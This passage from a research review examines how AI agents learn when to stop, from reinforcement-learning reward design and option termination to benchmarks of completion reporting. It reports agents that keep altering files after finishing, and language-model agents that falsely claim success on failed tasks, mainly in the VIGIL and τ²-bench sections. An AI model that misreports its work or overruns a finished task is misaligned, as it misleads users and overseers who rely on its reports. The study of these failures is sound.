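*R* is the run's reward, *R̄* is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes a run's tokens more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight runs to train agents that answer questions by zooming in on parts of an image.

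Suppose eight runs all complete a coding task by step 10. Four stop there, and the other four continue to step 20, opening files and rerunning tests without changing anything that matters. All eight receive a reward of 1, which equals the group average, so every advantage is 0. The model therefore learns nothing about stopping from this group.

Now suppose that three of the four late runs break the code. There are five rewards of 1 and three of 0, so the average is 0.625 and σ is about 0.484. The five successful runs each get an advantage of about +0.77, and the three spoiled ones get about −1.29. The model does learn something about overrunning, because the late runs' average advantage is about −0.77. But the one late run that did no damage gets the same +0.77 as the four that stopped on time. The first ten steps of each spoiled run, which completed the task correctly, get the same −1.29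 as the steps that broke the code.

Damage is usually much rarer than this. If each late run had a 1% chance of spoiling the result, a group with four late runs would contain a spoiled run only about 4% of the time. The other 96% of groups would look like the first example.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived a more general result for an idealised version of this kind of training:

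rate of change of *I* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

The formula was derived for tool use, so *I* is the share of runs in which the model uses a tool, *C* is the success rate of those runs, and *D* is the success rate of the rest. The same algebra applies to any other habit that a run either has or lacks, including acting after completion. In the first example, *C* and *D* are both 1, so the share of runs with the habit stays the same. In the second, *C* is 0.25 and *D* is 1, so the share falls. If extra checks catch real faults often enough to make *C* larger than *D*, the share rises, however many steps the checks take. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each possible run separately. In a real model, an update that encourages one habit may also change others, so a harmless overrun could still become more or less common by accident.

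Groups in which every run earns the same reward are common. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted them in *ARBOR* while training three sizes of Qwen3 model to answer questions with a search engine. Every run was correct in 23.5% to 30.1% of groups, depending on the size of the model. Adding the groups in which every run was wrong or earned the same partial credit brought the total to between 40.7% and 48.0%. As an agent gets better at a task, more of its groups will be all correct, so it gets less feedback about when to stop on the tasks it does best.

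Even when rewards differ, a single number has to cover the whole run. In an example from Chen, Niu and colleagues, an agent that crops irrelevant parts of an image, misses the evidence, and then guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds the right sign and reads it. On their hardest set of questions, training on final answers raised accuracy by 28.6%, while an AI judge's rating of the searches behind the correct answers fell by 8.4%. Averaged over six sets, the rating hardly changed, from 81.99 to 82.08 out of 100. This kind of training seems to leave search habits mostly unchanged, without consistently making them worse.

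### What discounting changes

Discounting later rewards is one way to make late stopping matter. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a discount in its formal statement of when an agent should stop gathering information. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 to an agent that stops at step 10, and 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 to one that stops at step 20.

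Of the eight successful runs, the four that stop on time now get advantages of +1 and the four late ones get −1, even though their rewards differ by less than 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the group has no bigger ones. If instead two runs fail, three succeed at step 10 and three succeed at step 20, the advantages are −1.72, +0.69 and +0.46, so training encourages the late runs too, only a little less. The recipe for Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent, omits the division, which would keep the effect of a discount small in both cases.

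Discounting also encourages some premature stops. Suppose that at step 10 there is an 85% chance that the work is complete, and ten more steps of testing and repair would raise it to 93%. Stopping now is worth 0.904 × 0.85 = 0.769, and continuing is worth 0.818 × 0.93 = 0.761. Discounting therefore favors stopping, although many users would wait for the extra eight points. Raising the discount factor would reduce these premature stops but weaken the pressure to stop on time. Many developers avoid this tradeoff by not discounting. The objective in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, for example, is just the expected terminal reward.

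### Time limits that look like endings

Training episodes also end because time runs out, and for years it was common for reinforcement learning software to confuse this with the end of the task. Many algorithms learn by *bootstrapping*, which means updating the estimated value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. After a step with reward *r* that leads to state *s*′, the target for the update is

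*r* if the task has ended, and *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) if it has not

where *v* is the current value estimate and γ is the discount factor. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that developers often used the first target at a time limit too. The agent then learned that nothing of value could happen after the cutoff. It usually couldn't see the clock either, so the same state sometimes seemed to be the end and sometimes didn't.

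An experiment in a small grid demonstrated the problem. One goal was worth 50 and another 20, each move cost 1, staying put was free, and the episode ended after three steps. The standard agent headed for the nearest goal even when it had too little time to get there. An agent that knew how many steps remained stayed put in those cases, which is the best policy if the limit is part of the task. A third agent bootstrapped at the cutoff, meaning it counted the reward it estimated would follow if the task continued. It learned to head for the larger goal, which is the best policy if the limit exists only for training.

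The same two corrections changed how a simulated one-legged robot behaved. When it could observe the time remaining, it learned to dive forward just before the end to gain a little distance. When training bootstrapped through the cutoff, it learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated robots that often reached them. OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate *termination*, when the task has ended, from *truncation*, when something else has cut the episode short. Gymnasium now reports them separately, and Jaxnasium, published in October 2026, keeps the distinction.

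Handling time limits correctly keeps an agent from learning that a cutoff is an ending, but it does not teach the agent to recognise a real one. The hopping robot has no finished state to recognise. GRPO has no value estimate to bootstrap from, so developers who use it must decide how to treat a run that reaches its limit. If they score the final state as usual, they can reward an agent that completed the task but never stopped.

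### What the experiments show

In the training of DeepSWE, a reward given only at the end failed to teach the agent when to stop. Its developers trained it on about 4,500 programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The agent had a tool for submitting its work but could earn the reward without using it. According to Together AI, an agent might solve the problem within ten steps without knowing it, go on to "patch random files", and still get the reward. As training reinforced such behaviour, performance could collapse. The developers therefore excluded from training every run that reached its limit on steps, time or text. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed the collapse.

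This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test, but it doesn't isolate overrunning. The exclusion also removed runs that had failed and were making no progress, and Together AI doesn't report how many steps came after completion. Excluding a run is also weaker than penalising it, because the agent gets no feedback from having run to the limit. The average number of steps per run rose during training even with the exclusion. Some of those steps were probably worthwhile. In one example, the agent's fix passed its own test, and the agent then tested unusual inputs and ran the project's existing tests, which could catch faults the first test missed.

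In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems using a program that runs code, and varied the reward. When the reward depended only on the final answer, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. They then continued training but deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, and the average fell to 2.8. Accuracy stayed about the same on two of three tests and dropped from 40.0% to 35.8% on the third.

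That is good evidence that the reward affects how much an agent does. But Zeng and colleagues counted tool calls throughout the solution that the model might not have needed. They did not measure what the model did after it had the answer.

Other experiments had the opposite result. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that answers questions about images dropped from about 0.63 tool calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, while one first rewarded for using tools made three to five.

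Hu and colleagues got different results from the same reinforcement learning by changing only the starting model. They first trained three copies of a model on example solutions with one tool call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three sets also shared a group of examples without tool calls. Each copy then went through identical reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer.

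| Tool calls in the examples | Runs that used a tool, before and after | Final accuracy with tools available | Final accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the third copy got 43.5% of questions right with tools available and 63.5% without, so it could improve a lot by not using them. The first copy ended up equally accurate with and without tools, and still used them in three-quarters of its runs. Both results fit the formula fairly well. Training on outcomes removes harmful extra work but can leave harmless extra work in place indefinitely.

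None of these experiments varies what an agent experiences after completion and counts the resulting overruns, so the claim that terminal rewards cause overrunning rests mainly on argument. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks with and without a small penalty for each step after completion, then measure how often each version achieved the goal but failed to end with a correct report, as Chen and colleagues did for household tasks. There is a similar gap in research on systems where a lead model directs several others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found nothing in its collection that directly trained the lead model to decide when to stop. The systems it covers stop when an outside check passes or when they reach a fixed number of steps.

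### The same training can produce premature stops

If all eight runs in the example fail instead, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. An agent that gave up after two steps gets the same feedback as one that nearly completed the task. In the search experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, every run was wrong in about 14% of groups. The agent also has no reason to learn to search if a quick, lucky guess succeeds as often as a careful search, because *C* then equals *D* in the formula.

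Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, argue that rewarding only the final answer leaves agents prone to both searching too long and giving up too soon. During training, they sometimes interrupted an agent with an instruction to stop searching or to continue for one more step. An agent trained without these instructions scored 0.380 on average, compared with 0.411 for one trained with them. They removed both kinds of instruction together, so the result doesn't show which error lowered the score more. Final-answer rewards can't be the only cause of either error, since Liu, Qu and colleagues found both in off-the-shelf models before training them in when to stop.

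*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured unnecessary searches and missed searches separately in six search agents trained with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Between 3.8% and 8.4% of the agents' searches were unnecessary, because the model could have answered the query from memory. Among the steps in which an agent relied on memory, between 33.9% and 57.6% contained a mistake, which the paper counts as a failure to search. These percentages have different denominators, and skipping a search is not the same as ending a run, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that terminal rewards mainly produce agents that do too much.

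Wu and colleagues then gave one of these agents an extra reward for avoiding unnecessary searches. The share of unnecessary searches fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, but the share of mistaken steps from memory rose from 47.5% to 52.7%, and the agent answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

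## What do learned termination rules in hierarchical reinforcement learning do?

A terminal reward gives an agent very little feedback on when to stop a whole task. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into subtasks, each with its own rule for when it ends, so an agent makes many stopping decisions in a single run. Researchers have trained these rules in several ways and found that a learned rule can be quite different from a test of whether the subtask is complete.

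### Options and interruption

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines the standard building block, the *option*, as a triple (*I*, π, β). The *initiation set* *I* contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The *termination function* β gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches. In an option for opening a door, *I* contains the states in which a door is present, π is a policy for reaching for the knob and turning it, and β gives a high probability of ending once the door is open. When the option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

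A designer can also set β to 1 when something goes wrong, for example when a robot docking with its charger loses sight of the charger. The designer can add a time limit too, but β must then depend on what has happened since the option began and not just on the current state.

A handwritten β like the one for the door tests whether the option is complete. But Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can often do better by interrupting an option before it is complete. Let *Q* be the total reward the agent can expect if it continues with the current option, and let *V* be what it can expect if it chooses afresh. The agent interrupts whenever *Q* is less than *V*, so each interruption replaces a worse continuation with a better one. If these values are accurate for a fixed higher-level policy, interrupting never lowers the expected reward from any state, and raises it from every state where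 an interruption might follow.

In one example, an agent crosses an open space using seven controllers, each of which steers it to a different landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent follows each controller all the way to its landmark, and 474 if it cuts corners by switching controllers early. The best possible route takes 425. In another example, one controller brings a moving mass to rest halfway to its destination and a second takes it the rest of the way. The trip takes over 200 steps if the mass stops halfway, and 121 if the second controller takes over before it stops.

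Both agents gain by leaving a subtask incomplete. This makes sense for a landmark that matters only as a way to reach the goal. It would be a bad way to treat a subtask the user asked for, such as notifying everyone about a meeting, unless the reward depended on completing it.

### Learning β from the reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, introduced a method that learns the options' policies, their termination functions and the higher-level policy together, all from the task's reward. When the agent reaches a new state with an option still running, it can expect

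*U* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*V*

because it continues with probability 1 − β and chooses again with probability β. A small increase in β changes *U* in proportion to *V* − *Q*. Training therefore raises β where the current option is worth less than a fresh choice and lowers it where the current option is worth more. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, *V* is simply the best option's value.

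Suppose the current option is worth 0.95 and the best one is worth 1.00. With β at 0.2, *U* is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.96. With β at 0.6, *U* is 0.98, so training raises β. This is a gradual version of interruption, and it doesn't check whether the current option has achieved anything.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms joined by doorways, where the agent has to reach a goal. When the agent had four or eight options, they tended to end near the doorways, even though nobody had specified doorways as useful places to choose a new option.

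### Why learned options end at almost every step

If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, the current option's value *Q* can equal the state's value *V* but never exceed it. Training therefore raises the termination probability β wherever another option looks better and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so β never falls. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) points out that another option often looks better during training only because the value estimates are noisy. Late in training, many options last just one action.

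Bacon and colleagues had already noticed that their options became shorter over time. They considered this unsurprising, since an agent can in principle solve any such task by choosing one action at a time and earns no extra reward for continuing an option. To counter this, they added 0.01 to *Q* − *V* in the training signal, so that β would fall if the current option was nearly as good as the best.

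### Charging for each new choice

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this remedy in *When Waiting is not an Option* by arguing that choosing an option takes more computation than following one. The agent should therefore receive a penalty, the *deliberation cost* η, each time an option ends. An option that lasts ten steps incurs this penalty only once in those ten steps. With the penalty included, training lowers β whenever *Q* − *V* + η is positive.

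In the example above, *Q* − *V* is −0.05. A deliberation cost of 0.1 turns this into +0.05, so β falls. The expected reward gives the same result. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.6 still increases *U* from 0.96 to 0.98, but the expected charge rises from 0.02 to 0.06, so the net value drops from 0.94 to 0.92. The agent now keeps an option that is slightly worse than the best one. A deliberation cost therefore makes an option run longer, unlike the step costs discussed earlier, which make an agent stop sooner.

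In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100% when there was no deliberation cost. When the cost was added, an agent playing Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, kept the same option along a path and ended it at certain intersections.

The size of the cost strongly affects performance. In one version of the method, the score in the game Hero was 2,625 with no cost, 20,100 with a cost of 0.02 and 13,490 with a cost of 0.03. The best cost also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards in the example were ten times as large, the gap between the two options would be 0.5, and a cost of 0.1 would no longer stop β from rising. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, found that the benefit in simulated robot movement did not increase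 steadily with the cost, and suggested learning the cost instead of setting it by hand.

### Training β to make endings predictable

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained β without the task's reward. Their method, the Termination Critic, trains β to make an option's final state as predictable as possible, while the policy inside the option still learns from the reward. It measures unpredictability by *entropy*. An option that ends equally often at each of four doorways has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0.

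In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes, the Termination Critic learned faster than option-critic with a deliberation cost. The Termination Critic's options mostly ended in small, distinct areas. Option-critic's termination probability β tended to become either 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere, so some options ended immediately and others hardly ever ended.

A predictable ending isn't necessarily useful, though, because an option that always ends at the wrong door has the same entropy as one that always ends at the right door. In practice, training tends to make an option end in whichever state it visits most. The method also assumes that every option ends eventually. An option that never ended would have no final states, so its entropy score would be perfect. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen, but they say that finding a general way to prevent it is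 an open problem. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) also trains β without state values, but its method is designed to produce options that differ from one another.

### Does learned termination improve performance?

In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) compared option-critic's learned termination with the simplest alternative, setting the termination probability β to 1 so that the agent chooses a new option at every step. They argue that termination trained on the task's reward has no reliable advantage.

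Their theory analyzes the rule that they say this training approaches, under which an option continues only if its value is strictly greater than *V*. Proposition 1 covers an agent that uses the same value estimates to choose options and to decide when to end them. *V* is then the highest of the option values, so no option can exceed it, and the rule ends the current option at every step, exactly as if β were fixed at 1. If that option is already the best, the agent immediately chooses it again.

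Theorem 2 covers an agent whose higher-level policy explores by adding a bonus to options it has seldom tried, but whose termination rule uses the estimates without the bonus. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so the second is better on average. Each option contains two actions, and the agent begins by trying all four once, finishing with the option that gives 0.5. There is a 1 in 16 chance that both trials of the better option give 0, which leaves the agent with an estimate of 0 for that option and 0.5 for the worse one. The bonus eventually leads the higher-level policy to propose the better option again, but the termination rule continues the worse option because its estimate is higher, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate of the better one.

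Liu and Jing measure the damage by *regret*, the expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. After *T* steps, the regret is at least (*T* − 2)/64 with this termination rule and at most 64 ln *T* + 2.2 with β fixed at 1. Over a million steps, that is at least 15,600 with this rule and less than 900 with β fixed at 1.

This is a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example in which the termination rule helps. If one option always pays 1, the other always pays 0 and the agent starts on the better one, the rule keeps it from trying the worse one again, while an agent with β fixed at 1 keeps going back to check. These examples don't contradict the interruption theorem, because it assumes accurate values and a fixed higher-level policy, and an agent that is still learning has neither.

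The main experiment used Four Rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal. Liu and Jing varied the number of options and how often moves went wrong, and trained agents with 350 random seeds per setting. The table shows how many more or fewer steps agents with learned termination took than agents with β fixed at 1, over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes.

| What can go wrong with a move | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
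|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| 1 in 3 chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
| 1 in 2 chance of slipping | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
| 1 in 3 chance of jumping to a random cell | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| 1 in 2 chance of jumping | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |

Learned termination helped in all five settings with two options and hurt in all five with eight. This fits the theory, because a higher-level policy has more to explore with eight options, and the termination rule can block more of that exploration. But the pattern was not clear in agents that used neural networks. With eight options, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 29.0% in one environment and increased it by 16.4% in another, and both results were too uncertain to tell whether it helped or hurt.

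These figures also include the effects of exploration during training. In a second version of the task, where every step cost 1, Liu and Jing froze the trained agents and calculated their expected number of steps exactly. With eight options, the averages were 117 for learned termination and 122 for β fixed at 1, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the reward was different, this doesn't show whether the reversal in the table would remain under the same kind of evaluation. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from about 960 to about 120 under both rules, so agents can benefit from having more options even if every option ends after one step.

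Liu and Jing trace that improvement to a fault in the policies inside the options. The original learning settings were so aggressive that an option could settle on the first action that looked good in a state and never try another. In one set of runs, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. With eight, however, the extra options served as backups, and all of them were stuck in only 4% of states. When Liu and Jing instead made a single option act randomly 10% of the time during the second half of training, its expected number of steps fell from 307 to 55, and all 350 runs improved.

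Their argument applies to termination functions trained only on the task's reward. They describe the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic as stopgaps, but leave a formal analysis of both to future work.

### A cost that depends on the alternatives

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replaced the fixed deliberation cost with one that varies by state. The cost of ending an option is how much more that option is worth than the best alternative, or zero if it isn't worth more. If the current option is worth 1.00 and the best alternative 0.80, the cost is 0.20. If they are worth 0.95 and 1.00, the cost is zero and the termination probability β rises, whereas a fixed cost of 0.1 would have kept the worse option going. The agent can't learn this cost by maximising its reward, because any cost reduces the reward and training would set it to zero. Ammoura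 and colleagues therefore train a separate estimate to match the gap in value.

In Four Rooms, their agents reached the goal in an average of 19.1 steps, compared with 26.6 for standard option-critic and 30.2 for the better of two fixed costs. A method whose cost depends on how long the option has already run took 68.7 steps, though its options lasted by far the longest, at 27 steps each. Standard option-critic's options lasted only 1.5 steps on average, and more than half of its terminations led straight back to the same option.

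The difference was larger in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, when the goal moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the adaptive cost reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost. The size of this advantage is uncertain because each method had only ten seeds and results varied widely between seeds. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the success rates were 97% for the adaptive cost, 88% for the fixed cost and 89% for the duration-based cost.

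It is not obvious why the adaptive cost helps. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, the cost is positive only when the current option is already the best, and the policy would just choose that option again if it ended. The cost may help by discouraging random switches while the agent explores. Ammoura and colleagues did not include an agent with β fixed at 1, which would have been a useful comparison.

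### From subtasks to whole tasks

When β ends an option, control returns to the higher-level policy and the run continues. Ending an option too early therefore does little harm, because the agent can choose it again on the next step, whereas an agent that ends its whole run too early usually can't resume. Learned options tend to end too often, while the typical failure for a whole run is to continue after the task is done, as when an agent turns on a lamp and then keeps moving around the house.

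The higher-level policy has no β of its own. In the definition by Sutton and colleagues, β becomes 1 in every option when an episode ends, so the options stop when the environment ends the run. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, lists an extension of option-critic to more than two levels, but the top level still needs something else to end the run. A developer could let the top level choose a stop action, but a terminal reward alone would give it little incentive to stop promptly after completion.

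Some recent robot systems use a model trained to recognise directly when a subtask has ended. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Orchestra, a system that first turns an instruction into an ordered list of subtasks. One model then proposes the robot's next movements while another estimates which of eleven stages the current subtask has reached. If the estimate is the last stage, Orchestra discards the proposed movements and starts the next subtask.

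A single camera image may not be enough for this judgement. If the instruction is to uncover a block and then cover it again, the scene at the end of the first subtask is also the scene at the start of the second. Giving the evaluating model six recent frames instead of one raised the share of switches it made on time from 77.0% to 96.6%, with 500 cases per setting. If errors were independent, the chance of making ten consecutive switches on time would be about 71% with six frames and 7% with one.

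The model learns these stages from each frame's position in a demonstration. In a 110-frame demonstration, the last ten frames count as the final stage. The model therefore learns what the end of a demonstration looks like, which usually but not always means that the subtask is complete. *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) uses a similar estimate based on the positions of the object and its target. The robot moves on only after the estimate exceeds 0.9 twice in a row, which gives some protection against a single bad reading. If it moves on too early, it could drop the object, because it opens its gripper at that point.

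Recognising the end of one subtask also doesn't guarantee that the next can begin. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) describes robot skills that have a condition for ending (β in the options framework) but none for starting (an initiation set), so one skill can succeed but leave a state that the next cannot start from. The paper proposes checking the view from the robot's wrist camera before starting a skill.

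Orchestra ends its plan when it passes the last subtask on the list, so in this system the judgements about subtasks do determine when the agent stops. If the list leaves out a step, the robot can complete every subtask and still stop prematurely. Wen and colleagues therefore measure task success separately from the agent's decision to end the plan.

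## Can current models tell when a task is complete?

Orchestra uses a separate model to judge completion, but in most language-model agents the model that does the work also has to judge whether it is finished. Researchers have tested this ability by having models report their progress and comparing the reports with the actual state of the world. A few have also looked for the judgement in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Models do well when the evidence is plain and the question is direct, but much worse when they have to infer completion from a camera view or from a log that contains a mistake. In some cases, they fail to report something they could have stated correctly if asked.

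### Household tasks with no success signal

VIGIL, the test by Chen and colleagues, puts a model in control of a simulated robot in a house. It scores completion (W) separately from completion with a correct closing report (B). Its 1,000 episodes are split evenly among eight kinds. The shortest allow five steps for tasks such as reporting whether a microwave is open or closed. The longest allow 40 and require the robot to clear an obstacle first. At each step, the model receives one camera image and a text record of its last 20 turns, but no signal of whether its actions worked. To end an episode, it has to submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off", which a fixed rule compares with the simulator's hidden state.

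InternVL3.5-38B completed about as many episodes as Doubao-Seed-1.8 but had a B score less than half as high because it often failed to report completion. It completed 399 episodes and ended 174 of them with a correct report. In 201 others, it ran out of steps without reporting. Most of its actions after completion were commands to move around the house. Doubao failed to report in only 17 of its 404 completed episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 20 models, in only 4 of 577.

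When the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail reported correctly, they did so soon after completion, with each model's average delay between 0.9 and 1.9 steps. The delays are short partly because a quarter of the episodes allow only five steps, but they still suggest that missing reports are a bigger problem than late ones. Chen and colleagues also rescored the same runs as if every one had ended with a report of success. This raised InternVL's B score from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though "success" is always the wrong answer when the question is whether something is open or closed. The rescoring lowered the scores of eight of the ten models, so their own reports were better than a blanket claim of success.

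Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It completed 252 episodes and falsely reported success in 650. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no measurable progress. A model might do this because it misjudges the scene, or because it is stuck and reports success in order to stop. Chen and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

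A model could also fail to report because it uses up its steps running into obstacles. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action, one for being too far from an object to use it and one for a blocked path. Neither signal indicates whether the task is complete. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 percentage points and its B by 13.0, so it reported nearly all of its extra completions correctly. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but its B rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but it more often made no report, and its B rose by just 0.9 points. Helping a robot move around therefore raises B very little if the model doesn't already end its episodes with correct reports.

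Reasoning before each action may help more. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B completed 39.2% of episodes and closed 18.9% correctly. The version that reasons first completed 30.7% but closed 26.4% correctly. This comparison covers one pair of models, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the difference.

### Losing track in the middle, or waiting at the end

VIGIL dates from May 2026 and does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Wang and colleagues tested both in September on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They instructed the models to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the current stage: still needing information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

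Eleven models attempted the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them mostly ignored the instruction to tag their messages, each tagging at most 10.1%. The table shows how often five of the other seven named the right stage. It also includes Claude Opus 5, which attempted most of the same tasks.

| Model | Correct while the task was partly done | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
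| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, make mistakes in the middle of a task, usually by naming a stage they have already passed. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 follow the work well but underestimate progress after completion, where every wrong tag they gave named an earlier stage.

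At least some of this holding back looks like reasonable caution. In the telecom tasks, the customer controls the phone, and the environment can count a fault as fixed before the customer has said so. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion in the 42 cases where the customer had not yet said something like "it works now". A good human agent might well wait for that confirmation too. The model also never reported completion in the 18 cases where the correct ending was a transfer to a human, which completes the agent's task but leaves the customer's problem unsolved. In the remaining 75 cases, it was right 65 times (87%). Wang and colleagues identified the confirmations by keyword, and they caution that the pattern does not establish why the models hold back.

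The second test, StageIF, removes the customer's influence by freezing 12 scripted scheduling and support tasks at fixed points, so that every model responds to the same history. Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly 98.8% of the time on StageIF, compared with 63.6% on τ²-bench. The history of a finished StageIF task shows each step succeeding, which leaves little reason for caution.

StageIF's main comparison covered seven models. Six were more reliable at finished checkpoints than at earlier ones, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, was right at 97.9% of finished checkpoints but at no more than 21.7% of any earlier kind of checkpoint. The models mostly failed by leaving out the report or calling the next tool when they should have reported first. Naming the wrong stage was a minor cause, unlike on τ²-bench.

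### Does the model not know, or not say?

Wang and colleagues tested several ways to repair these reports. Telling the model which stage the task had reached closed at most about a sixth of the gap in the six models that had a clear one, so working out the stage was not their only difficulty. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points. A simpler rule, to mark only the final reply of a finished task, worked far better. Nine models followed it correctly 99.0% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% when they had to tag the stage throughout. Models can therefore recognise the end of a short task almost perfectly when the tool results make it obvious and they have nothing else to report.

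Wang and colleagues also asked some models about the stage separately after the models had omitted a tag. The models answered correctly 98.1% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the right answer was always that the model still needed information, but it shows that a model that omits the report may still judge the stage correctly. But when a model had wrongly said that a task was completed, asking again produced the same wrong answer in all 820 cases.

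Models also use "completed" differently from the benchmark. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for a task's unfinished second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses, though the user's task was equally unfinished in both versions. A model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do itself. That reading is understandable, but it could end a run too early when several agents share a task and each one's report decides whether the whole run ends.

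Wang and colleagues tested how much the ending rule matters in practice by having eight models carry out the 12 scripted tasks under different rules, with 576 runs per rule.

| What ends the run | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| A completion tag, or a reply with no tag | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| A reply with no tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| The harness's own check of the state | 81.1% | 18.6% |

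A run stalled when the model spoke to a user who had nothing to add. Under the first rule, a missing tag ended 22.7% of runs, while a false claim of completion ended only 1.6%. Under the third rule, a completion gate, the harness sends the model back to work if the task is unfinished. The gate's advantage depends heavily on the wording of the message that sends the model back. When that message did not also tell the model to fill in missing details with defaults, the gate did no better than the tags, at 40.8%. The runs with tags also had extra instructions to follow, so the table does not isolate the effect of the ending rules.

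### False reports of success

Agents sometimes report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight families of models. The benchmark's own check marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using lists of phrases such as "has been processed" and "I'm unable to". The agent falsely claimed success in 616 cases, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. In a sample of 200 failures, human readers agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

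False claims made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so a customer who is told that a refund has gone through has no way to check. In telecom, the customer can see whether the phone works. If the agent wrongly says that the fault is fixed, the customer can object and the conversation continues. This fits the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which the newer models tended to wait for the customer to confirm before reporting completion.

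Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind, and it produced just 15 false claims. The sorting method may also contribute, because it counts a transfer to a human as an honest failure and some telecom tasks call for a transfer. A better test would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer can check the result.

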